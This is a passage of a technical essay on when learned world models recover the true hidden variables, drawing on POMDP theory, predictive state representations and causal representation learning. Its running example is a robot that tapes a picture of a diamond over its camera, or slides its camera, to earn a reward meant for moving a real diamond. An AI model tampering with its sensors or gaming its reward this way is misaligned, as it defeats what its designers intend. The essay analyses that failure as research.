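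Zhang, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs*, prove that under certain conditions a model that fits the data almost as well as the true one must also have nearly the right hidden rules. The simpler version of the theorem requires the agent to try every action with some minimum probability after every observation, and every hidden state to keep recurring. When there are more hidden states than possible observations, as in the room, the theorem also requires different hidden states to produce different distributions of observations. The room fails this condition even with the loose picture, because three of its four states show a diamond with certainty. The conditions are sufficient but not always necessary, and watching the loose picture for long enough does distinguish it from a real diamond. But Zhang and colleagues also show that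 without this condition on distributions, some systems have hidden rules that no method can recover.

If an action is not in the training data, the model's prediction for it must come from the model's prior or architecture. A network trained on data of the robot holding other flat objects in front of its lens might generalize to the picture, but the designer couldn't tell from the training loss whether it had.

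### States made only of predictions

*Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) proposed describing a system without hidden states. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, and its prediction is the probability that the observations will occur if the agent takes the actions. In a predictive state representation, the state is a list of such predictions, chosen so that they determine the predictions for all other tests.

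"Predictive Representations of State" gives the example of a line of five positions with a reset position at the right end. Floating moves the system one step left or right at random, and resetting returns it to the right end. The observation is 1 only if the system was already at the right end when the agent reset it, and 0 otherwise. Immediately after a reset, another reset is certain to give a 1. The probability falls to 0.5 after one or two floats, to 0.375 after three or four, and eventually towards 0.2. An ordinary belief state for this system lists five probabilities, one for each position. Two predictions can replace it: the probability of a 1 if the agent resets now, and the probability of a 1 if it floats once and then resets.

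In that compact version, the rule for updating the predictions is nonlinear. Littman and colleagues also proved that if a system has a finite hidden-state model, a linear version needs no more tests than the smallest such model has states. *Predictive State Representations* (2012) proves that predictive states can also model some systems that no finite hidden-state model can.

This approach shows exactly what a model can learn about the room from its camera. If the picture never comes off, the model needs only one prediction, the probability that a diamond will be in view after a wait. That probability is 1 whether the camera sees a real diamond or a picture, and the two cases also match on every longer test. Littman and colleagues write that knowing the outcomes of all possible tests would mean knowing everything about the system. This is true of the system as a source of observations, but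 somebody could know every outcome without knowing whether there is a diamond in the room.

With the loose picture, the diamond comes back into the state, expressed as a prediction. If a diamond is in view now and $w$ is the probability that it will still be in view after a wait, then the probability that it is real is

$$P(D) = 10w - 9$$

A prediction of 0.99 corresponds to a 0.9 probability that the diamond is real, and a prediction of 0.98 to a probability of 0.8. So an error of one percentage point in predicting the next view becomes an error of ten points in the probability that the diamond is real. If the picture fell off only once in a thousand steps, $w$ would range only from 0.999 for a diamond that is certainly fake to 1 for one that is certainly real. With a permanent picture, $w = 1$ whether the diamond is real or fake.

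Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, prove that a goal given as a reward on hidden states need not be any function of the predictive state, linear or otherwise. Each test in the predictive state has a list of probabilities, one for each hidden state. A linear function of the predictive state can express the reward if and only if the reward's own list of values, one for each hidden state, is a weighted sum of those lists.

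In the room with the permanent picture, a reward for real diamonds fails this test because it must differ between states with identical predictions. Baisero and Amato's formula for the closest linear approximation gives a reward of two thirds whenever a diamond is in view, real or not. With the loose picture, the reward passes because it equals ten times the probability that a diamond is in view after each of the next two waits, minus nine times the probability that one is in view after the next wait.

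One of Baisero and Amato's examples involves no tampering. An agent moves along a corridor of five cells, picking up a load at one end and dropping it off at the other, and never observes whether it is carrying anything. Because the load affects no observation, the predictive state leaves it out. The best linear approximation of the reward then assigns half the reward at either end regardless of the load, which makes standing still at one end appear to earn more than carrying loads. Baisero and Amato solve this by adding expected rewards to the quantities the state predicts. This works only if the rewards depend on the hidden load, because the observations alone provide no information about it.

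### Is the true model the simplest?

One might reply that data alone never determine which model is true, but that a preference for simple models will usually pick the true one. Hibbard's prior in favour of short programs is based on this idea, and it works well in some cases.

Suppose the room has a clock on the wall. The clock is hidden while the picture covers the lens, and when the picture falls off, the clock has moved on by exactly the number of steps that passed. The simple explanation is that the clock kept running behind the picture. In a rival model, the clock ceases to exist, something else counts the steps, and a new clock then appears with the right time. This model predicts the same views but needs extra rules. If the room also contains a lamp, a fan and a cat, the rival model needs extra rules for each of them, while the true model still needs only one variable for the covered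 lens.

Without the clock, and if the picture never comes off, the false two-state model predicts as well as the true model but leaves out one of the true model's variables. A learner with a prior for short programs will therefore choose the false model, and more data won't change that.

The loose picture falls between these cases. If describing the picture takes 100 extra bits of program, the saving of 0.0047 nats per step offsets them after about 15,000 steps with a diamond in view. A preference for simplicity therefore favours a hidden variable only when that variable shortens the account of the observations, regardless of whether it matters to the designer.

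Neural networks also don't search for the shortest program. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted trajectories accurately even for solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to output the force on each planet. Newton's law is short and had generated all the data, but the network's forces followed a nonsensical law instead. That law also differed depending on which data the network was applied to.

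*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to specific design choices. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so it had to learn which positions were close together. Giving the network continuous coordinates and adding noise to its training inputs made it predict well. With a long window of past positions, it internally fitted an ellipse to the whole orbit, as Kepler did, while with a short window it computed forces from the latest positions, as Newton's theory does.

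This is good evidence both that networks can find the true law and that prediction alone doesn't make them find it. A short window works for planets because their last two positions are enough to determine the next one, but it wouldn't suit every problem. In the room with the loose picture, a network that used only the last two views would have no record of whether the agent had fetched or taped ten steps earlier.

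### Which variable is the world?

Now suppose the model learns every state of the room with the loose picture and assigns the right probabilities. It has two variables, $X$ and $Y$. One action makes $X$ true with probability 0.6, and $X$ then stays true. Another action always makes $Y$ true, and $Y$ becomes false again with probability 0.1 per step. The view shows a diamond if $X$ or $Y$ is true.

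This describes the room if $X$ is the diamond and $Y$ is the picture. It describes a different room equally well. In that room, $X$ is a sticker that the robot manages to press onto the lens 60% of the time and that never comes off. $Y$ is a real diamond that the robot can easily put on a sloping shelf but that tends to roll off. The equations and the data are the same in both rooms, and only the meanings of the variables differ. Nothing in a model trained on observations and actions shows which variable stands for something in front of the lens and which for something on it.

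A learner could also describe the same four states using $X$ and a variable for whether $X$ and $Y$ agree. The theorem by Zhang and colleagues guarantees recovery of hidden states only up to renumbering, and four states can be numbered in 24 ways. A reward written for one numbering can mean something else under another. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which one model represents 90% confidence that the world is in state 1 as (0.9, 0.1), and another represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that takes those numbers as input would encourage opposite behaviour in the two cases.

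Zhang and colleagues suggest matching the learned states to their intended meanings using what the designer already knows about each state, such as a distinctive pattern of sensor readings. Shaw and colleagues tested something similar with an agent that was meant to go to the middle of a simulated hallway, where its readings are ambiguous. When they rewarded the readings themselves, the agent made unnecessary resets, because being uncertain of its position produced the same mix of readings as being in the middle. When they instead rewarded the learned state with the most unpredictable readings, the agent behaved correctly once it had enough data.

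This worked because no other place in the hallway had the same pattern of readings. The most obvious pattern for a diamond is a camera image of one, and the picture was made to match that pattern.

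## When does learning from observations recover the world's own variables?

The room with one camera had only four states, and even if a model learned them all correctly, it could still be unclear which of its variables represented the diamond. A real camera produces thousands of numbers per frame, each of which depends on many hidden quantities, so a model first has to find the variables. Causal representation learning studies how to do this.

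### Undoing the observation map

The standard set-up begins with a list of hidden variables, $z = (z_1, \dots, z_N)$, such as positions, angles and brightness. The observation map $g$ turns them into an observation $x = g(z)$. The learner receives only $x$ and trains an encoder $f$, whose output $\hat z = f(x)$ is the model's latent state. The encoder's success depends on the combined map

$$\hat z = h(z), \qquad h = f \circ g$$

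The encoder undoes $g$ perfectly if $h$ leaves every variable unchanged. Observations alone can't guarantee this, because they contain no information about the order in which to list the variables or the units to measure them in. An identifiability theorem instead gives conditions under which unlimited data restrict $h$ to a small family, such as reorderings or rotations.

Suppose a diamond lies on a shelf and the camera sits on a rail. Let $z_1$ be the diamond's position and $z_2$ the camera's offset from its normal place. The walls are also in view, and they shift in the image when the camera slides but not when the diamond moves, so a single frame is enough to work out both numbers. This makes $g$ invertible, as the theorems below require. If a picture were taped over the lens, $g$ would no longer be invertible.

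### A scramble that leaves the data unchanged

The oldest results come from independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to split mixed signals into statistically independent sources. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) reviews the linear case. Linear ICA can recover the sources if they don't follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve). When the sources are Gaussian, rotated versions of them fit the data equally well, so no amount of data can identify the originals.

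Nonlinear mixing is much worse. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that without some limit on the mixing function there are always infinitely many solutions, and they showed how to construct whole families of them. (A journal version followed in 1999.) The key step is that for any two random variables $x_1$ and $x_2$, one can build a function of both that is independent of $x_1$. One such function is

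$$u(x_1, x_2) = P(X_2 \le x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1)$$

The variable $u$ is the rank of $x_2$ among the values that occur with a given $x_1$. Ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever $x_1$ is, so $x_1$ carries no information about $u$. This makes $x_1$ and $u$ independent "sources" from which the data can be reconstructed exactly. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out that, absurdly, any observed variable, such as the brightness of a single pixel, could then count as an independent component.

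Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, gave a construction that scrambles all the variables together. Starting from independent hidden variables, it replaces each by its percentile, and then converts the percentiles to scores on the standard bell curve. Next it rotates the list of scores, using a rotation that mixes every score into every other. Finally it undoes the first two conversions. With $F$ for the conversion to percentiles, $\Phi$ for the cumulative bell curve and $A$ for the rotation, the scramble is

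$$S(z) = F^{-1}\big(\Phi\big(A\,\Phi^{-1}(F(z))\big)\big)$$

The construction works because a cloud of independent standard Gaussian scores is perfectly round, so rotating it leaves its distribution unchanged.

For example, let the diamond's position and the camera's offset each be uniform between 0 and 1. The camera stays at 0.5 while somebody moves the diamond from 0.5 to 0.9. The normal scores go from (0, 0) to (1.28, 0), a 45-degree rotation takes the new pair to (0.91, −0.91), and converting back gives (0.82, 0.18). Only the diamond moved, but both scrambled coordinates changed. A model built on the scrambled coordinates still generates every image with the same probability as the true model, so a learner given only a set of images has no basis for choosing between them.

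Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven data sets. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the method, and without labels the researchers found no way to identify the models that separated the variables well. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that the theorem concerns arbitrary data sets and does not account for the structure of real ones. A method may therefore recover the true variables in practice, but only because its built-in biases happen to suit the data.

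### Contexts, sparsity and interventions

The impossibility results assume that the learner has only unordered snapshots. An agent also has the order of its frames and often some information about the circumstances in which it recorded them. This extra information restores identifiability when scrambling the variables would change how the information relates to the images.

An auxiliary variable is an observed quantity, such as the time of day or a control signal, that changes how the hidden variables behave. A scramble that preserves the hidden variables' distribution in one context will usually distort it in another. *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (Sandilya, Liston and Grosenick, 2026) applies this idea to world models. Its theorem assumes that observations are a smooth, one-to-one function of the hidden variables. The next state may depend only on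 the present state and the auxiliary variable, and the hidden variables must evolve independently of one another given both. Their distributions must also come from a certain standard family and vary across contexts in enough different ways. Under these conditions, the learner recovers each hidden variable separately, up to reordering the variables and an invertible rescaling of each one.

Sandilya and colleagues tested this by training a small map on top of a frozen diffusion model, a network that generates video frames by removing noise. They report near-perfect recovery of blocks of variables, and in a simulation of a falling body they recovered exactly which variables influenced which. But they warn that when the conditions hold only approximately, the learned coordinates may mix variables within a block. A blockwise score can't rule out such mixing, so if the diamond and the camera were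 in the same block, a model could score well without separating them.

Sparsity methods rely on the fact that most things depend on few others. A robot's task may depend on the diamond's position but not on the color of the wallpaper. Mixing the two in a model's latent state makes more of its coordinates relevant to the task, so a penalty on the number of relevant coordinates discourages mixing. *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proves that a penalty of this type separates the task-relevant variables from the rest, but the guarantee does not extend to separating the relevant variables from one another. In this framework, a variable is relevant if it affects the task through the agent's actions. A robot that steers by its camera will move differently when the camera has slid, so the camera's offset may well be grouped with the diamond's position.

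Interventions give a stronger result. Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, consider hidden variables that may cause one another, and collect several data sets in which somebody has interfered with them. Their theorem for any number of variables makes these assumptions:

- The learner knows how many hidden variables there are. Their causal graph has no cycles, and no two causal influences cancel exactly.
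- All data sets share the same observation map, which is smooth and has a smooth inverse.
- The probability densities are smooth and positive everywhere.
- For each variable there are two data sets in which somebody intervened on that variable alone. Each intervention cuts the variable off from its causes and draws its value from a new distribution.
- The learner knows which data sets form a pair, but not which variable the pair concerns.
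- The ratio of the two new densities has a nonzero slope everywhere.

Any model that fits all the data sets and satisfies the same assumptions then has the right variables and causal graph, except that the variables may be in a different order and each may be rescaled by an invertible function.

The main step of the proof is to divide the density of one data set in a pair by that of the other. Everything the two have in common cancels, including the factor that accounts for the change of coordinates from $z$ to $\hat z$. Let $p_i$ and $p_i'$ be the two distributions from which somebody drew $z_i$, and let $q_j$ and $q_j'$ be the model's distributions for the coordinate it treats as the target. What remains is

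$$\frac{p_i(z_i)}{p_i'(z_i)} = \frac{q_j(\hat z_j)}{q_j'(\hat z_j)}$$

The right side depends only on the learned coordinate $\hat z_j$, and the left side always rises or always falls with $z_i$. So $z_i$ must be a function of $\hat z_j$ alone.

In the room with the shelf, an experimenter could record one session with the diamond placed at random but mostly on the left and another with it mostly on the right, then do the same with the camera on its rail. For Gaussian placements, a shift in the average position is enough. With only two hidden variables, one intervention on each is enough if there is also a session without intervention and the distributions don't match by coincidence. Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested the two-variable case on 50 simulated systems. Models with the right graph and targets usually fitted new data best, and only those models recovered the hidden variables.

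Pushing the diamond ten centimetres from wherever it lies doesn't cut its position off from its causes, because the new position still depends on whatever determined the old one. Such imperfect interventions are generally not enough for full recovery and may leave groups of variables mixed. Other theorems relax some conditions but tighten others. According to von Kügelgen and colleagues, Varici and colleagues allow nonlinear causal relations between the hidden variables but require a linear observation map, which a camera doesn't have.

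### The Gaussian world

Observations over time provide further information, because physical quantities tend to change gradually and a distorted version of a quantity often changes faster than the quantity itself. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) uses this observation to prove a theorem about LeJEPA, an existing method. LeJEPA trains an encoder on pairs of related views, such as two nearby video frames, without labels or interventions.

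In the world they study, the hidden variables are independent standard Gaussians. From one view to the next they follow

$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\eta$$

where $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\rho$, a number between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the two views. The learner solves

$$\min_h\; \mathbb{E}\,\|h(z') - h(z)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(z) \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_N)$$

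The first part, alignment, pulls the two latent states together. The constraint requires the latent state to have a standard Gaussian distribution, which stops the encoder from mapping everything to the same point. Since this fixes the variance of every coordinate at 1, the loss equals

$$2N - 2\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}[h_i(z')\,h_i(z)]$$

The best encoder is therefore the one whose coordinates are most strongly correlated from one view to the next.

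A hidden variable itself has correlation $\rho$. Its square, shifted to have mean zero, does worse:

$$\mathbb{E}[z'^2 - 1 \mid z] = \rho^2 z^2 + (1-\rho^2) - 1 = \rho^2 (z^2 - 1)$$

So a quadratic distortion keeps a correlation of only $\rho^2$. More generally, any function of Gaussian variables is a sum of Hermite polynomials, which play the role that sine waves play for periodic functions, and a polynomial of degree $d$ keeps a correlation of $\rho^d$. Polynomials of different degrees don't correlate with each other across the two views. If a coordinate of $h$ has a share $w_d$ of its variance at degree $d$, its correlation is therefore

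$$w_1\rho + w_2\rho^2 + w_3\rho^3 + \dots \;\le\; \rho$$

with equality only if $w_1 = 1$. With $\rho = 0.95$, a coordinate with a tenth of its variance in quadratic terms has a correlation of 0.945. The loss is small, but an encoder at the optimum can't afford it, so $h$ has to be linear. The Gaussian constraint then forces $h(z) = Qz$, where $Q$ is an orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation or a reflection.

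This is consistent with the impossibility result of Locatello and colleagues. When the hidden variables are standard Gaussians, the conversions in their scramble cancel and only the rotation $A$ remains. LeJEPA's theorem excludes every curved scramble and leaves only this rotation. More data of the same kind can't remove it, because rotating $z$ and the noise together keeps the equation for $z'$ in the same form with the same $\rho$, so the rotated model and the original are observationally equivalent.

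Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse for worlds in which the hidden variables are independent, their distribution doesn't change over time, and the noise is additive and independent of the state. In these worlds, only Gaussian variables guarantee linear recovery. For other distributions, the slowest-changing function of a variable still always rises or always falls with it, but along a curve. The function can be a straight line only if the slope of the log-density is also a straight line, which is true only of the Gaussian. In linear ICA, by contrast, the Gaussian is the only distribution that prevents recovery.

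Besides Gaussian variables, the theorem requires a linear pull towards the average, as in the equation for $z'$. For example, it doesn't cover a process that flips the sign of every value between −1 and 1, even though that process preserves the Gaussian distribution.

Real training never reaches the exact optimum. A third theorem bounds the error by

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h(z) - Qz\|^2 \le D + (\varepsilon + D)^2, \qquad D = \frac{\delta}{2\rho(1-\rho)}$$

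where $\delta$ is the excess alignment loss and $\varepsilon$ measures how far the latent state's covariance is from the target. Take two hidden variables, with a total variance of 2, and let $\delta = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0$. At $\rho = 0.95$ the bound is about 0.12, which is useful. At $\rho = 0.999$ it is about 30 and guarantees nothing. Frames too close together are nearly identical whatever the encoder does, so a low loss on them is weak evidence.

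### Random poses and purposeful ones

Klindt and colleagues first tested the theory on synthetic data. They measured recovery by $R^2$, the share of the variance in the hidden variables that a linear function of the latent state explains. $R^2$ stayed above 0.999 for up to 2,048 hidden variables, and reached 0.9994 for 4,096 after they enlarged the training batches. They matched the encoders' architecture to the observation map, so the result is better evidence for the theorem than for what an ordinary network would learn.

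Recovery also depends on the latent dimension. When the world had eight variables and the encoder only four outputs, $R^2$ was 0.49, because the encoder kept a four-dimensional part of the hidden state and discarded the rest. Klindt and colleagues leave open which part it keeps, so an encoder with too few outputs could discard information about the diamond.

The most informative experiment uses Reacher, a simulated arm with a shoulder and a wrist. The encoder receives images of the arm at 64 by 64 pixels. In the isotropic condition, Klindt and colleagues drew the two joint angles from the Gaussian world above and rendered the poses. $R^2$ rose from 0.67 at $\rho = 0.3$ to 0.95 at $\rho = 0.9$ and above. In the goal-directed condition, they took pairs of frames from 10,000 episodes in which a trained policy moved the arm towards targets. The best results came from frames eight steps apart,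 where the latent state explained 80% of the variance in the shoulder angle and 78% in the wrist angle. The two angles explained only 50% of the variance in the latent state, and no other spacing gave a higher figure. With consecutive frames, $R^2$ was 0.71 for the shoulder and −0.03 for the wrist, so a linear readout could not recover the wrist angle.

The arm, the renderer and the encoder's design were the same in both conditions, so the difference must come from how the poses were sampled. Which aspect of the sampling was responsible is less clear, because the policy's poses weren't Gaussian, the two joints changed at different rates, and the shoulder sometimes turned past half a circle. Klindt and colleagues also scored every encoder on the same Gaussian-sampled images, which included poses that the policy rarely produced. They recommend exploration that resembles an undirected random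 walk, which is hard for an agent with a task to follow because its data normally come from purposeful behavior.

Cameras usually move less than the things they film. Suppose the camera's offset has a correlation of 0.99 from frame to frame and the diamond's position has 0.95. The square of the camera's offset then has a correlation of $0.99^2 \approx 0.98$, which is still higher than the diamond's. If training only requires two uncorrelated outputs with unit variance, the best encoder outputs the camera's offset and its square, and leaves out the diamond. Klindt and colleagues observed this kind of substitution in a test. The encoder avoids it only if the fastest variable changes less than twice as fast as the slowest.

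The true hidden variables behind natural photographs are unknown, so the theory can only be tested indirectly. Klindt and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict annotated factors such as pose, color and background from the learned representations. Average accuracy was 0.68 for LeJEPA, compared with 0.59 and 0.63 for two other methods trained on the same images and 0.5 for guessing. LeJEPA's lead is consistent with the theory, but an accuracy of 0.68 is far from recovering the variables.

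### Planning in rotated coordinates

If $h(z) = Qz$, a planner can work with the latent state without ever finding out what $Q$ is, provided that its costs don't depend on the choice of axes. Klindt and colleagues' planning theorem requires

$$\ell(Rz, a) = \ell(z, a) \quad \text{for every rotation or reflection } R$$

for the cost $\ell$ of each step, and the same for the cost of the final state. The best plan in the latent space is then also the best plan in the world, at the same cost. The proof substitutes $Q$ for $R$, which shows that every sequence of actions costs the same in both descriptions. The theorem concerns the encoder and takes for granted that the model has learned what the actions do.

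The main application is reaching a goal. The designer supplies a goal frame, the encoder turns it into a latent state, and the objective is to minimize the squared distance to that state. Rotating the latent space rotates the goal along with every other state, so the distance doesn't change. In tests on 30 pairs of start and goal poses, straight lines in the latent space of the isotropically trained Reacher encoder corresponded to nearly straight joint movements, whose length was statistically indistinguishable from that of the ideal paths. Encoders trained on the policy's data gave longer, curved movements.

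### What a rotation does to a reward

In the room with the shelf, measure the diamond's position $z_1$ and the camera's offset $z_2$ in standardized units. Suppose training ends at a rotation of 45 degrees:

$$\hat z_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad \hat z_2 = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt 2}$$

The designer wants the diamond moved to the right. While the camera stands still, $\hat z_1$ rises whenever the diamond moves right, so the designer rewards $\hat z_1$. Moving the diamond by one unit then raises the reward by about 0.71, but so does sliding the camera by one unit. If the diamond is heavy and the rail has a motor, the agent will slide the camera instead.

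The model represents both movements accurately, and the diamond's position can still be recovered as $z_1 = (\hat z_1 - \hat z_2)/\sqrt 2$. But the reward is attached to the wrong direction in the latent space. A single coordinate is an even worse guide when there are more variables. If training picks a rotation of $N$ variables at random, the diamond's position accounts on average for $1/N$ of the variance of any one coordinate, or 1% when there are a hundred variables.

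The planning theorem gives no protection, because a reward for the diamond alone depends on the axes. A rotation by 90 degrees would turn it into a reward for the camera. In an appendix, Klindt and colleagues list linear value functions among the objectives that the rotation doesn't affect, as long as the engineer specifies the weights in the learned coordinates. The planner will then optimize the objective as written, but a weight on $\hat z_1$ corresponds to equal weights on the diamond and the camera in the world, which isn't what the engineer intended.

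A goal frame does better. If it shows the diamond in the right place from a camera in its normal position, the cost is

$$\|\hat z - \hat z^*\|^2 = (z_1 - z_1^*)^2 + (z_2 - z_2^*)^2$$

where the asterisks mark the goal values. Sliding the camera away from its normal place now raises the cost just as misplacing the diamond does, whatever the rotation. In this idealized world, then, a learned latent state supports a goal that gives no credit for moving the camera. The drawback is that the designer has to specify everything at once. The brightness of the lamp counts as much as the diamond, and an agent that can't easily shift the diamond may spend its time adjusting the lamp.

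### Removing the rotation

The rotation survives in the Gaussian world because all the variables have the same distribution and change at the same rate. Different rates break this symmetry, but LeJEPA's objective can't exploit the difference. If the diamond and the camera have correlations $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, a rotation by an angle $\theta$ gives the two latent coordinates correlations of

$$\rho_1\cos^2\theta + \rho_2\sin^2\theta \quad\text{and}\quad \rho_1\sin^2\theta + \rho_2\cos^2\theta$$

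These add up to $\rho_1 + \rho_2$ at every angle, and the objective depends only on the sum. A method that extracts one coordinate at a time can do better, because the first coordinate is most strongly correlated when it contains only the slower variable. Klindt and colleagues credit Sprekeler, Zito and Wiskott with proving in 2014 that this approach recovers independent variables one by one, each up to a function that always rises or always falls. They describe the practical algorithm as fragile and limited to about six variables, because errors accumulate from one extraction to the next.

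The theorem on auxiliary variables and the one on paired interventions remove the rotation too. Both leave the order of the variables undetermined, along with the scale and direction of each. The diamond and the camera could therefore come in either order, and each variable could run in either direction. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that further interventions can't reduce this ambiguity, because for any intervention on the true variables, there is one on the relabelled variables that affects the same number of them and produces the same observations. Somebody has to supply the missing information, for instance by noting in which pair of sessions the diamond was moved. Once the diamond's variable is identified, a reward for having the diamond as far right as possible requires only the variable's direction, while a reward for having it within ten centimetres of a plate also requires the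 scale.

Labels can also resolve the rotation directly. The diamond's position is a weighted sum of the $N$ latent coordinates, so in the ideal case $N$ sufficiently varied labelled frames determine the weights. In some of these frames, the camera must have moved independently of the diamond. If the camera was in its normal place in every labelled frame, then $\sqrt2\,\hat z_1$ and $(\hat z_1 - \hat z_2)/\sqrt2$ both match the labels perfectly, though only the second is the diamond's position. A regression that penalizes large weights would select the second. But if the camera had moved in step with the diamond in every labelled frame, the same regression would select $(z_1 + z_2)/2$, and the agent would be rewarded as much for sliding the camera as for moving the diamond.

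## Do those guarantees hold when the agent can alter its own sensors?

Theorems about recovering hidden variables mostly assume that each observation is enough to work out the state behind it, that the data vary enough, and that the relation between state and observation stays the same. A camera that slides on a rail and keeps the walls in view can meet all three conditions. Taping a picture over the lens violates the first, and if the agent has never used tape, its data violate the second. Whether tampering also violates the third depends on what the designer counts as part of the state.

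### What a history adds to an image

Training can't enable an encoder that receives only single images to distinguish a real diamond from a perfect picture of one. Giving the encoder the whole history of observations can help, but only if another observation contains some trace of the missing information.

*One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* (2026) has a minimal example, in which a point turns around a centre by a fixed angle $\theta$ per step and the agent observes only one of its two coordinates. Picture a lamp on a wheel of radius 1, seen edge-on, with the wheel turning by 30 degrees per step. If the lamp is at height 0.5 and rising, its next height will be 0.87, and if it is falling, its next height will be 0. A model that receives only the latest height can't tell which, and training it to predict many steps ahead doesn't help. Two successive heights are enough. Write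 $y$ for the height and $w$ for the coordinate the camera doesn't show. Then

$$y_t = \cos\theta\; y_{t-1} - \sin\theta\; w_{t-1}$$

and the agent can solve for $w_{t-1}$ unless $\sin\theta$ is zero. After that, it can calculate every later position.

The agent's own actions are also evidence. In an example from *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (2026), a robot picks up a block and its gripper then disappears from view. The next image may not show whether the robot is holding the block, but this may be clear from the action it took, later images or a description of the final state.

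Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *CaRiNG*, proved what they believe to be the first identifiability theorem for observation maps that aren't invertible. They assume that a window of recent observations determines the hidden state:

$$z_t = m(x_t, x_{t-1}, \dots, x_{t-\mu})$$

One of their examples is an afterimage. If each observation is the current signal plus half of the previous observation, then $z_t = x_t - \tfrac12 x_{t-1}$, so recovering the signal takes two consecutive observations. The other conditions resemble those for auxiliary variables, with the past serving as the auxiliary variable, and the learner again recovers each variable up to reordering and rescaling. It does not recover the observation map itself, which is a notable gap if the concern is changes to that map.

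In a simulation with three hidden variables and only two measurements, Chen and colleagues scored recovery by the average correlation between each true variable and its learned counterpart. Their method scored 0.933. TDRL, an earlier method that assumes an invertible map, scored 0.627, and its correlation for the variable lost in measurement was 0.03. A model that used the history but did not enforce independence scored 0.750, so the history alone explains only part of the gain. On videos of traffic accidents, where vehicles often block one another from view, the new method answered 41.2% of questions correctly, compared with 37.3% for TDRL. Nobody knows the true hidden variables in those videos, so recovery could not be scored there. When Sandilya and colleagues ran the method on three other simulated systems, it scored 0.129 for a falling body, 0.509 for a robotics data set and 0.075 for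 a walking robot. The first two systems came from an existing benchmark.

The assumption about the window is also strong. In the room with the loose picture, the picture stays up for another 20 steps about 12% of the time, so a window of 21 frames that all show a diamond could come from a real diamond or from a picture. A longer window makes such cases rarer but never rules them out. The record of actions, which the CaRiNG model leaves out, resolves some of them. If the room was empty when the agent taped up the picture, and the agent hasn't fetched since, the diamond in view is fake. But if the agent has fetched once behind the picture, the outcome depends on chance and the record doesn't show it, so only further waiting reduces the doubt.

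Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Identifiability of Hierarchical Temporal Causal Representation Learning*, drop the requirement that observations determine the state exactly, so their observation map can include noise. They use later observations as well as earlier ones. For a single layer of hidden variables, three adjacent observations (previous, present and next) are enough, because they are independent of one another once the present state is known.

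With finitely many states, the main step of their proof becomes a short piece of matrix algebra. Let $F$ contain the probability of each next observation given each present state, and let $B$ contain the joint probability of each present state and each previous observation. Let $D_x$ be the diagonal matrix with the probability of the present image $x$ in each state. The joint probabilities of the previous and next observations are $M = FB$. If we count only the cases where the present image is $x$, they are $M_x = F D_x B$. When these matrices are invertible,

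$$M_x M^{-1} = F D_x F^{-1}$$

The left side comes from the data. Its eigenvalues are the probabilities of image $x$ in the various states, and its eigenvectors show what each state leads to next. If two states give every image with the same probability, they share an eigenvalue for every $x$. Any mixture of their eigenvectors is then also an eigenvector, so this calculation can't tell the two states apart. The theorem therefore requires any two different states to produce different distributions of present observations. Li, Fu and colleagues call this condition easy to meet, and it probably is for their example of interest rates and stock prices. The room doesn't meet it, and it also didn't meet the similar condition for recovering hidden rules from a good fit.

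Zhang, Amin and colleagues use the same loophole to construct rival models. If two hidden states produce identical observations, they mix those states with an invertible matrix and adjust the transition probabilities to match. As long as the mixing is slight enough that no probability becomes negative, the result is a valid model that isn't just the original with its states renumbered, yet predicts the same observations whatever actions the agent takes.

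Similar conditions appear in neighbouring fields. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), efficient algorithms for learning to act from rich observations need hidden states to produce distinguishable observations. *Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (2026) uses data from deliberate perturbations of cells, but its proof still relies on an invertible observation map. *Causal Representation Meets Stochastic Modeling under Generic Geometry* (2026) studies non-invertible maps for hidden events in continuous time, such as those behind biological signals. Researchers have relaxed invertibility by replacing it with other conditions on what can be inferred from the observations, but a good enough forgery violates those too.

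### Actions the agent has never tried

Even if every image reveals the full state, as with the camera on its rail, the agent still has to learn what its actions do. The Gaussian result for LeJEPA does not cover this, because its pairs of frames came without actions.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, add the actions. Their world has $d$ hidden variables, which follow

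$$z_{t+1} = A z_t + B a_t + \xi_t$$

where $A$ describes how the state evolves by itself, $B$ describes the effect of the action and $\xi_t$ is independent Gaussian noise. The agent receives $x_t = g(z_t)$ through an unknown invertible map. The hidden state has a standard Gaussian distribution that doesn't change over time, and states and actions are jointly Gaussian. An encoder $h$ and a predictor $F$ learn together by minimizing

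$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h(x_{t+1}) - F(h(x_t), a_t)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x_t) \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_d)$$

Two margins determine whether they succeed. The representation margin depends on the covariance of the predictable part of the next state, $R = \mathrm{Cov}(A z_t + B a_t)$:

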